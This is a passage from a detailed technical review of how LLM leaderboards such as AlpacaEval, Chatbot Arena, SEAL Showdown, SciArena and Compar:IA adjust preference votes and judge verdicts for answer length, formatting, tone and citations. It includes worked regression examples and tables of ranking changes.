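The regression also needs variation in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for it. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data contain no evidence of how they would do at equal length, which violates the condition statisticians call positivity.

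If every answer is longer than the baseline's by at least three times s, tanh is close to 1 and the length term in the formula is practically constant. A model term of −0.3 with a length contribution of +0.4 then fits the judgments about as well as a model term of 0.1 with no length effect. The corrected win rate would be 42.6% in the first case and 52.5% in the second. The penalty on φ favours the smaller length effect, so the long-winded model keeps most of its advantage. A benchmark that always shows the reference answer first has the same trouble separating quality from position.

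Something similar may have happened to one of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' own models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers, which made its own answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate then looked too high compared with its result on MixEval-Hard, which checks answers against known solutions. They suggest prompting each model for shorter and longer answers to supply the missing variation.

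### Two simpler corrections

Users of AlpacaEval had proposed other ways to allow for length, and Dubois and colleagues tested two of them.

The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter, then averages the model's win rates on the two groups. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 instructions and wins 60% of those, then wins 30% of the remaining 105. Its raw win rate is 56.1% and its balanced rate is 45%. The 105 shorter answers get half the weight in the balanced rate, and the estimate gets noisier as the smaller group shrinks. The method also doesn't equalise the lengths, since the longer answers may be longer by a page and the shorter ones shorter by a sentence.

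The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that grows with the model's average excess length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions for calculating this divisor, and a logistic function worked best. The result no longer behaves like a win rate because it can exceed 100%. For example, a terse model that wins 70% of its comparisons and has a divisor of 0.6 would score 117%.

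The table compares the methods on three measures. The rank correlation measures how closely each method's ranking of models matches Chatbot Arena's, where 1 means the order is identical. Sensitivity to prompting is the summary figure from the test of brief and detailed answers. The last column shows how far truncation raised a score above the raw 3.7%.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to prompting | Gain from truncation, in percentage points |
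|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate fails badly on truncation, probably because the few intact answers that were slightly longer than the baseline's formed one whole group and so counted for half the score. Length normalisation resists truncation better than the regression, and Dubois and colleagues say it does surprisingly well for such a simple formula. They preferred the regression for its results on the other two measures and because its output is still a win rate.

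### Agreement with the human ranking

AlpacaEval's most advertised figure is the rise in rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, calculated from the 38 models in both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a typical difference of about four places between the two rankings, and 0.98 to about two. Dubois and colleagues tested the increase by resampling and got a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the improvement is likely but not well established.

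The 0.98 correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (April 2024) reported a correlation of only 0.908 for the length-controlled win rate on 20 of the top models. LMSYS was introducing a rival benchmark, Arena-Hard, which scored 0.941 in the same comparison. But the leading models perform similarly, so they are hard to rank, while any sensible benchmark can rank many models correctly when the sample includes weak ones.

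Dubois and colleagues validated their scores against Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking, which was not adjusted for style. They call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its visitors may judge answers by surface features. A few months later, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that length and markdown strongly affected that ranking. The validation therefore compares a score adjusted for length with a ranking that still rewards it. By this measure, a judge that liked long answers exactly as much as Arena's visitors do would look better than a judge that ignored length.

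The rise in agreement can still be useful evidence about how the judge weighs length. Suppose a given amount of extra length adds h to the log-odds that people choose an answer, and j to the log-odds that the judge does. The raw judge is off by j − h. The corrected score gives length no weight, so it is off by h. The correction brings the score closer to people's choices only if j is more than twice h. If h is 0.2 and j is 0.5, the error falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If j is 0.3, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because removing the whole effect overshoots. On this simple account, the better correlation suggests that the judge gave length more than double the weight that people gave it. It wouldn't show that people's taste for length is a bias, or that zero is the right weight.

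AlpacaEval's earlier data on human annotators do not clearly support so large a difference. According to the benchmark's documentation, when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the annotators chose the longer one 64% of the time. The three GPT-4 judges in the documentation's main table that agreed best with people chose it 65% to 68% of the time. But the maintainers generally left judges with a stronger preference for longer answers out of that table, and one GPT-4 judge that agreed with people slightly better chose the longer answer 73% of the time. All these figures come from the first version of the benchmark, which used older models and just 16 crowd workers. They also combine small and large differences in length, so they may hide a gap between people and judges that appears only when one answer is much longer than the other.

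The human figure may be too high. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, only slightly less often than a single annotator did (65.7%). AlpacaEval's maintainers suspect that their crowd workers often put style ahead of facts, as Wu and Aji's did.

The correction may also have improved agreement by removing the effect of a feature correlated with length, such as the use of lists. In the same data, the main GPT-4 judge preferred an answer with a list over one without 69% of the time, and people did so 61% of the time, a wider gap than for length. If longer answers contain more lists, φ will absorb part of the judge's preference for lists. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include a term for lists, but AlpacaEval corrects only for length. Isolating the effect of length requires a controlled experiment, such as one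 with length-matched reference answers, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* uses this approach.

### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval no longer ranks the leading models. Its official leaderboard file last changed on 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software vendor Klu, so the file contains none of the frontier models of 2026.

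Researchers in preference training still use the length-controlled rate to compare training methods on small open models. The usual baseline is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) reports that its variant of DPO raised the length-controlled rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 19.2% to 22.7%, and the raw rate from 17.7% to 21.1%. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled rate as its main measure. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports both rates and warns that its results on Arena-Hard, for which it had no length-controlled score, may reflect length as well as quality.

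The choice between the two rates can change which method ranks higher. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that trails DPO on the raw rate, 44.8% to 47.5%, but leads it on the length-controlled rate, 49.0% to 48.2%. The DPO model's answers were about 10% longer.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable, because "equal length" means equal to the baseline's answers and papers use different baselines. *MixDPO* (2026) replaces the standard baseline with its own model from before preference training. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that was AlpacaEval's first baseline, and finds that the correction lowers the score of the model with the longest answers by 4.6 points.

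The standard judge may also be gone. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that on 26 March 2026 OpenAI shut off gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses. The baseline's answers are still saved, but without the old judge researchers can only reuse its verdicts or switch to a new judge. A new judge may weigh length differently, so they would have to estimate φ again for every model they wanted to compare.

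## Style control on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

AlpacaEval's regression adjusts the verdicts of a single LLM judge. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's team introduced style control, a similar regression that adjusts the votes of the site's human visitors for formatting as well as length. The site's text leaderboard now ranks models with style control by default.

According to Arena, researchers from UC Berkeley's SkyLab started the site. They first ran it within LMSYS and later turned it into a company, LMArena, since renamed Arena. *Does style matter?*, a 2024 LMSYS post by team members Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, sets out the method. It gives the example of a terse model that writes accurate answers and good code, and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, attractively formatted answers. A plain Bradley-Terry score mixes substance and style together, and style control tries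 to separate them.

### Four extra terms

The method adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, one for each feature of style:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

As before, a and b are the scores of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a style coefficient, the weight that the regression gives to that difference. The features are the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature,

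z = normalise[ (x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B) ]

where x_A might be the number of tokens in A's answer and x_B the number in B's. The regression estimates the model scores and the style coefficients together. The leaderboard then ranks the models by their scores alone, which amounts to predicting the votes with all four differences held at zero.

Dividing by the sum turns an absolute difference into a relative one. Li and colleagues compare answers of 500 and 520 tokens, which readers would hardly tell apart, with answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but the fraction is 0.02 in the first and 0.33 in the second. AlpacaEval's length term would treat the two gaps alike. The fraction also levels off as the ratio of the lengths grows. It is 0.33 for an answer twice as long as its rival, 0.5 for one three times as long and 0.8 for one nine times as long. It equals the tanh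 of half the natural logarithm of the ratio, so both methods use a tanh curve, but AlpacaEval applies it to the difference in length and Chatbot Arena to the logarithm of the ratio.

The fraction works less well for markdown, because many answers have none. One header against no headers gives a fraction of 1, the same as twenty headers against none. If neither answer has a header, the fraction is 0/0 and the analyst has to set it to zero. The markdown terms therefore depend heavily on whether an answer has any lists or headers, and much less on whether it has too many.

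Normalising puts the four features on a common scale so their coefficients are comparable. In the usual normalisation, one unit of z is one standard deviation.

Arena estimates a single length coefficient from all the votes, which makes it far more precise than AlpacaEval's separate coefficients for each model. This also works better for a model that always writes at length, because other models provide the variation in length that it lacks. But using a single coefficient assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

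Suppose A usually writes twice as much as B. The scores a and b already account for A's average result against B, so the length coefficient comes mainly from votes where A's answer was unusually long or short. The regression then uses that coefficient to adjust for the usual difference in length between the two models, which assumes that voters respond to this difference in the same way as to departures from it. Short refusals that lose can also raise the coefficient, much as truncated answers did in AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible additional feature, but their first version did not include it.

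### The coefficients of August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with all four features, with markdown alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally good and their answers have equal formatting, but A's answer has a length advantage of one standard deviation, the sum in the exponent is the first figure, 0.249. A then wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%, of the votes. On the rating scale, this advantage is 0.249 × 400 / ln 10, or 43 points, nearly as large as the 49 points that separated two versions of GPT-4 in late 2023. The post does not give the standard deviation, but if it were 0.3, an answer with this advantage would be a little less than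 twice as long as the other answer.

An answer one standard deviation ahead on lists would gain about five points, compared with about four for headers and three for bold type. Being that far ahead on all three would add about 13 points, compared with 43 for length. LMSYS therefore calls length the dominant factor and the markdown effects second-order.

The second row of the table shows why it is risky to interpret such coefficients one at a time. Without length in the regression, the three markdown coefficients add up to 0.211, or 37 points, almost three times their total with length included. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so a regression without a length term attributes part of length's effect to markdown. The length coefficient of 0.249 could be inflated in the same way. If long answers win partly because they tend to contain worked examples, for instance, the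 regression attributes the effect of the examples to length.

### Changes in rank

The adjusted and unadjusted rankings differed most in the middle of the table, where many models had similar scores. The leaderboard team's code on Hugging Face defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. One model is statistically better than another if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above the upper end of the other's. Several models can therefore share a rank, and a small change in score can move a model many places.

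| Model | Plain rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Athene-70B | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

Without style control, five models shared sixth place: the four in this table and an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash. With style control, they ranked between fourth and 18th. The small, cheap models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell behind most of the larger ones, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On a subset of difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth to 11th.

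Claude 3 Opus gained only two places from the adjustment for length but eight from the adjustment for markdown, although length has a much larger coefficient. The adjustment changes a model's score by the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the model's style and its opponents' style, so a small coefficient can matter for a model with an unusual style. Opus probably used little markdown. The markdown-only regression also attributes some of length's effect to markdown, so the tenth place in the last column is more trustworthy.

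Li and colleagues begin their post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when "anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". The adjusted ranking agrees better with that experience. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the adjustment is right, because the experience prompted the adjustment. A proper check needs information from outside the votes, such as the benchmarks researchers later used to test adjusted rankings from the French arena Compar:IA.

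### What the team conceded

Li and colleagues say that their analysis is observational and that an unmeasured factor may influence both length and quality. They give the example of a question that needs reasoning, where a model that works step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. Voters who reward the right answer will then seem to reward length, and the length coefficient will be too large.

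An inflated length coefficient places models with long answers too low in the ranking and models with short answers too high. Suppose that only half of the 43 points reflects a preference for length itself, and the other half reflects better reasoning. Style control still subtracts all 43 points from a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents', so that model is rated about 21 points too low.

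The post calls length a confounder but adds that what counts as one is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues had called length a mediator in AlpacaEval. The calculation is the same under either label, since both teams set the length term to zero, but if length is a mediator, the adjusted ranking may leave out part of what readers valued. LMSYS published the adjusted ranking alongside the original. The team also announced plans for randomised trials of length and markdown, which could show how much of the coefficient is causal.

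### Tone and emoji

By early 2025, models on the site had become more effusive, and none of the four features measures effusiveness. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. They had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and classify the chatbot's tone into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic.

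The table gives the coefficients from two regressions, one with the earlier four features included and one without them.

| Feature | With length and markdown | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Number of emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

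The length coefficient was 0.238, almost the same as in 2024. Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones, and emoji made practically no difference once the regression controlled for tone. In the adjusted ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

The gap between very positive and neutral tone falls from 0.088 to 0.054 when the regression includes length and markdown. This suggests that nearly 40% of the apparent benefit of cheerfulness came from the longer and more heavily formatted answers that cheerful models write, although Chen and colleagues take the second column as a sign that positive tone matters "even without formatting".

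They also report that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These percentages are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. If recent models are both better and more effusive than older ones, as the opening of the post suggests, they would win many of these comparisons whatever their tone.

Tone is hard to treat as mere style. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from visitors who type prompts like "Roast me". The visitor wants a savage reply, so a polite one fails the task. The classifier could not take this into account because it was instructed to ignore the user's messages. Controlling for tone therefore removes some of the effect of flattery from the ranking, but also some credit for following instructions.

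### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

The experimental Llama in that ranking became the best-known case of a model tuned for the arena. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the leaderboard listed Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which differed from the Maverick that anyone could download. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it announced a change of policy.

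Sentiment control lowered the experimental model's rank, so part of its success was associated with features that the regression could measure. But tuning a model on people's votes can change anything that voters respond to, and the regression adjusts only for the features it includes. It included length and markdown from August 2024, but tone only after it had become conspicuous.

Statistical adjustment could not have corrected the other fault, which was that the public could not use the model that earned the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also from April 2025, reports a related practice in which some developers tested models privately on the site and disclosed scores selectively. This inflates scores even without any tuning. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 15 points above its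 true level. Style control does not remove this error, because the error comes from chance rather than style.

Arena addresses this through its entry rules. Its current policy, updated in April 2026, admits only models generally available to the public. Since September 2025, a model that Arena tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has collected enough new votes (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

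### From a second column to the default

For its first months, style control was a supplement to the main ranking. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from spring 2025 shows it as a second column of ranks, with Grok-3 first in the plain ranking and third in the adjusted one. Style control became the default view later that year, probably in May, when the site launched its new interface. A late October 2026 snapshot on the tracking site LLM Reference still labels it the default. Visitors who want to know which model people chose more often now have to look for the plain ranking.

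The coefficients seem steady enough for this role. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that they were fairly stable over time. This shows that voters' habits, or the confounders, were not changing quickly, but not which of the two the coefficients measure.

The effects of style vary across uses. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects on its Search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web, and returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking while it studied the difference. This was sensible, because a length coefficient from general chat could easily be wrong for answers full of sources.

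In May 2026 Arena extended the regression to adjust for two new biases caused by its interface. Since March it had been converting 10% of the sessions in which a visitor was chatting with one chosen model into anonymous contests between two randomly drawn models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

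Randomising which side each model appears on would stop the bias toward the left answer from favouring any model, but the bias would still shrink the leads between models. The new term restores those leads. Arena did not publish the size of the effect. The bias appeared among people who had come to get something done and were asked to vote along the way. Perhaps they read the left answer first and, if it was good enough, went on with their work.

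The second bias has a precedent in the 2025 data. LMArena had noticed that Gemini models did worse in the later votes of a session, when they had to continue from another model's answer, but that the drop was much smaller when that answer came from another Gemini model. A model may continue more smoothly from text that resembles its own. In the converted sessions, visitors who chose to chat with a Claude model, for example, may also like the way Claude models write. That would be a genuine preference, but adjusting for it is still right for a general ranking, since otherwise a company would get a bonus for having many regular users.

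### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched a rival leaderboard in September 2025 and adjusted it for a different set of features. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which registered users talk to a model of their choice and occasionally see a second answer from another model beside the first. The models' names stay hidden until the user has chosen between the answers. The regression always includes a term for appearing on the left and one for being the model the user was already talking to. Style control adds terms for differences in length, number of markdown elements and loading time.

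Longer answers won more often here as well. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures don't add up to 100%, mostly because of ties. Surprisingly, the answer that took longer to load was also more likely to win. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that an unmeasured confounder could be responsible instead.

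The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of six of the 13 models.

| Model | Plain | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

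The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from second to seventh when Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, but only to third with all three adjustments. Longer answers take longer to load, so the estimated effect of loading time alone probably included some of the effect of length, much as the estimated effect of markdown did in Arena's regression. The two Gemini models, which wrote the longest answers, lost the most when Scale AI adjusted for length.

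Unlike everything else on these lists, loading time is separate from the answer itself. The same text can arrive after two seconds or after twenty, and a reader who has both answers on the screen loses nothing if the ranking ignores which arrived first. Adjusting for loading time therefore carries little risk of removing a genuine preference about the text.

Regression is an awkward way to remove the effect of response time. A model may take longest on the prompts where it reasons most, and if that reasoning improves the answer, the regression will attribute the improvement to the wait and underrate thinking models. Scale AI found that thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts, though such prompts were too rare on its platform to affect the ranking much. The operator can avoid this problem by holding back the faster answer until the slower one is ready, as BigCodeArena and Copilot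 Arena do. Scale AI instead streams both answers as they are generated.

The markdown adjustment corrected something closer to a technical fault. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, and Scale AI displayed it unchanged. Adjusting for markdown moved o3 from ninth to fifth. The adjusted ranking is plausibly fairer, since a developer could get formatted answers from the same models by asking for them. With all three adjustments, however, o3 was back in ninth place.

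### Citations in SciArena

Some features are harder to assign to style. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an arena for questions about scientific literature. The system retrieves passages from relevant papers and gives the same passages to two models, each of which writes a long answer with citations. Researchers vote on the answers. The first 102 had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. By January 2026 the platform had 20,832 votes.

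Before anyone voted, Zhao and colleagues removed markdown by instructing the models to write plain text and having another language model clean up any remaining formatting. This removes the effect of formatting without any assumption about its size, but it can't show whether a table or a list would have helped. It also depends on the clean-up not changing the content.

For the rest, SciArena used Arena's regression. The length coefficient was 0.141, so a length advantage of one standard deviation wins about 53.5% of the votes, equivalent to 24 rating points. The paper compares this with coefficients of about 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena, the web-search counterpart, and concludes that SciArena's votes are less biased by length and more reliable.

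The coefficients are harder to compare if each refers to one standard deviation on its own platform. SciArena's answers all follow one format, so their lengths may vary less. If the standard deviation of the length fraction were 0.30 in Chatbot Arena and 0.17 in SciArena, voters with the same preference for length would produce coefficients of 0.249 and 0.141. Careless voting would also lower the coefficient, but that seems unlikely to be the explanation here. A second expert agreed with the first on 82% of a sample of early comparisons, and researchers who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time.

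The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.039 (seven points) in SciArena, compared with 0.209 (36 points) in Search Arena. Zhao and colleagues then used a language model, o4-mini, to check whether each citation supported the claim it was attached to.

| Type of citation | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant (in SciArena, also contradicting) | −0.154 | 0.27 |

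The researchers who voted in SciArena favored answers with good citations about as strongly as they disfavored answers with bad ones. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as good ones were, as one would expect if most voters never opened the citations.

Supporting citations are part of the substance of a scientific answer because they let the reader check its claims. Adding the number of supporting citations to the style terms would rank models as if they had all documented their answers equally well, discarding a difference that SciArena's voters were competent to judge. Search Arena does have a presentation effect to remove, but a single term for all citations would also remove the effect of supporting ones. An analyst could instead adjust only for irrelevant citations, comparing models as if they had none. Identifying those citations requires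 a person or model to read the sources, whereas counting tokens or headers takes only a few lines of code.

### The same votes with different controls

A later analysis of SciArena's votes shows how much these coefficients depend on the rest of the regression. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, took 12,249 comparisons that had a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. Besides the number of citations, they measured their diversity, using the Shannon index

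diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers twice each. An answer that cites one paper eight times has a diversity of zero. They also included length and a measure of how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, and let the effects vary between pairs of models, subjects and types of question.

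With these controls, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. If two answers cite the same four papers, the researchers would tend to prefer the one that cites each paper once. Length had no reliable effect (−1.2 points), and unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points.

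Zhao and colleagues had found small positive effects for both length and the number of citations in votes from the same platform. The two analyses differ in several ways, including the votes they use and how they measure length, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one cause with certainty. The most likely explanation is that longer answers with more citations usually also contain more information and draw on more papers, which is what voters wanted. On this reading, length has no remaining effect once the regression includes terms for content and diversity, and additional citations only add clutter. If so, style control with a length term alone would have penalised SciArena's models for giving informative answers.

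The finding about length does not hold even on similar data. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions with expert judges. Diversity again helped (by 11.7 points) and the number of citations again hurt (by 6.5), but length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points. Answers whose citations did not match their reference lists lost 10.1 points, which is reasonable because a reader cannot look up a source that is missing from the list.

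Hou and colleagues stress that all of these are correlations. They also gave the comparisons to four open-weight LLM judges, showing the answers in both orders. On SciArena's questions, one standard deviation more diversity was associated with a 5.2 to 7.5 point higher chance of winning with the LLM judges, compared with 1.8 points with people. The judges differed in whether they favored answers with more citations. On ResearchQA, they did not show the strong dislike of mismatched references that people did.

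The judges could not open the sources, and a small experiment suggests they relied on how the references looked on the page. Hou and colleagues introduced errors into the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. The answer lost between 5.9 and 20.1 points when the references had wrong publication years or scrambled titles, but only 2 to 4 points when swapped web addresses made the titles link to the wrong papers. A wrong link can matter more than a wrong year to a reader who wants to check a claim, but it is much harder to notice from the page alone.

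## A French public arena that tested adjusted rankings against outside benchmarks

In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues studied a ranking based on votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French Ministry of Culture runs with DINUM, the state's digital directorate. They adjusted the ranking for formatting, length and language, then compared the raw and adjusted versions with seven capability benchmarks that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven, but chance could easily explain the drops.

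### The votes and the answers behind them

Compar:IA requires no account and does not collect its visitors' age, profession or education. According to *compar:IA*, visitors tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and schools and universities use the site widely. The French Ministry of Culture puts the public dataset at about 208,000 preferences. Zilinskas, who works for Compar:IA, and his two university colleagues kept the French conversations with a clear winner and counted one vote per conversation. This left 137,293 votes, and the analysis covers the 116 models with at least 100 votes each.

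Visitors can keep chatting after they vote, and did so in 11.2% of these conversations. Measuring those conversations in full would include headings and paragraphs that appeared after the vote, so the researchers rebuilt each answer as it stood at the time of the vote. They also removed marked passages of hidden reasoning that some models had left before their answers.

Answer A won 49.94% of the votes. With so many votes, the standard error is only 0.13 percentage points, so a position term shared by all voters could hardly exceed 0.02. Zilinskas and colleagues note that the even split is consistent with the dataset's balanced construction. The split is evidence about voters' position bias only if A and B still match the sides of the screen where voters saw the answers.

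The regression is a version of Arena's style control, but it uses the difference between the two answers' counts without dividing it by their sum. Ten extra bold phrases therefore count the same whether the other answer has two or fifty, and the coefficients are not comparable with Arena's. Zilinskas and colleagues report them as changes in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. For example, a 19% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 54%, which equals about 30 rating points.

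### Bold type and the features that come with it

The researchers entered each of the five formatting features alone, then with the other four, then in a thirteen-feature model that added length and seven measures of language. All three versions included a score for each language model.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | In the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
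| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The joint model uses 127,092 votes because the rest lacked some language measures. On those same votes, the estimate for bold falls from +20.4% in a regression with only formatting to +11.0% (95% interval 8.8% to 13.6%) when length and language are added, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop. Bold's estimated advantage is 42 rating points when it is alone in the regression, 30 with the other formatting and 18 in the joint model.

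As in Arena's regression, the estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. If all differences are in standard deviations and r is the correlation between bold and headers, then approximately

coefficient of bold alone = own effect of bold + r × own effect of headers

Suppose bold and headers each add 0.10 to the log-odds and their correlation, r, is 0.6. If the regression includes only bold, its coefficient is 0.16, a 17% increase in the odds, because it also captures part of the effect of the headers that usually accompany bold. Including both in the regression gives each its correct coefficient of 0.10, an increase of about 11%.

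The joint model still doesn't isolate the effect of bold, because the same formula applies to anything the model leaves out. Suppose that neither bold nor headers has any effect, and voters respond only to how well an answer is organised, which adds 0.20. If organisation has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, a regression with bold and headers but no measure of organisation gives both a coefficient of 0.075, or about +8%. A table of real votes would look much the same whether voters were responding to the formatting or to the organisation. So the 27.0% includes the influence of whatever tends to accompany bold, and the 11.0% still includes the part of that influence that nobody measured. Neither figure predicts what would happen if someone added bold type to a finished answer.

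Length has a similar problem. Its coefficient is the largest of all when the researchers add it to the formatting features, but falls to +8.3% once they add language measures. One of these is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. The ratio's coefficient of −26.3% probably includes part of the reward for length, so the remaining 8.3% probably understates that reward.

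For a ranking, how credit is divided among overlapping features matters less than their combined contribution, because the adjustment removes them all together. Omitted features do more harm. For example, if bold text is associated with good organisation and the adjustment doesn't account for organisation separately, it takes away points that a well-organised model earned.

### Vocabulary variety

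The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), a measure of vocabulary variety that Arena's style control omits, has the largest positive coefficient in the joint model. It is the share of different words in a 50-word window, averaged as the window moves through the text. A window with 40 different words has a ratio of 0.8. Because the window size is fixed, the measure is nearly unrelated to answer length. An increase of one standard deviation in MATTR was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning (interval 14.9% to 18.9%), equivalent to 27 rating points.

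The researchers tested whether this result depended on how they measured variety. A different index of variety gave +12.7%. Leaving out common function words gave +11.7%, and leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, gave +13.3%. The link was also much stronger among answers longer than the median (+16.5%) than among shorter ones (+4.5%). The link with length was weaker among long answers (+6.3%) than among short ones (+44.6%). This pattern would make sense if short answers often leave something out, while long answers have usually covered the question and can lose by repeating themselves.

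Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling the measure of word variety "richness of vocabulary", because more specific answers also use more varied words. This makes the measure a doubtful candidate for adjustment. A developer can remove the bold type from an answer without changing its sentences, but can hardly change its word variety without rewriting it. A ranking that adjusts for word variety may therefore fail to credit answers for being specific or avoiding repetition.

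### Differences between tasks

The effect of bold varies a good deal between tasks. The researchers used French keywords to sort the opening prompts by task and repeated the formatting regression within each one.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9% | Yes |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7% | Yes |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1% | Yes |
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7% | Yes |
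| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1% | Yes |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | No |
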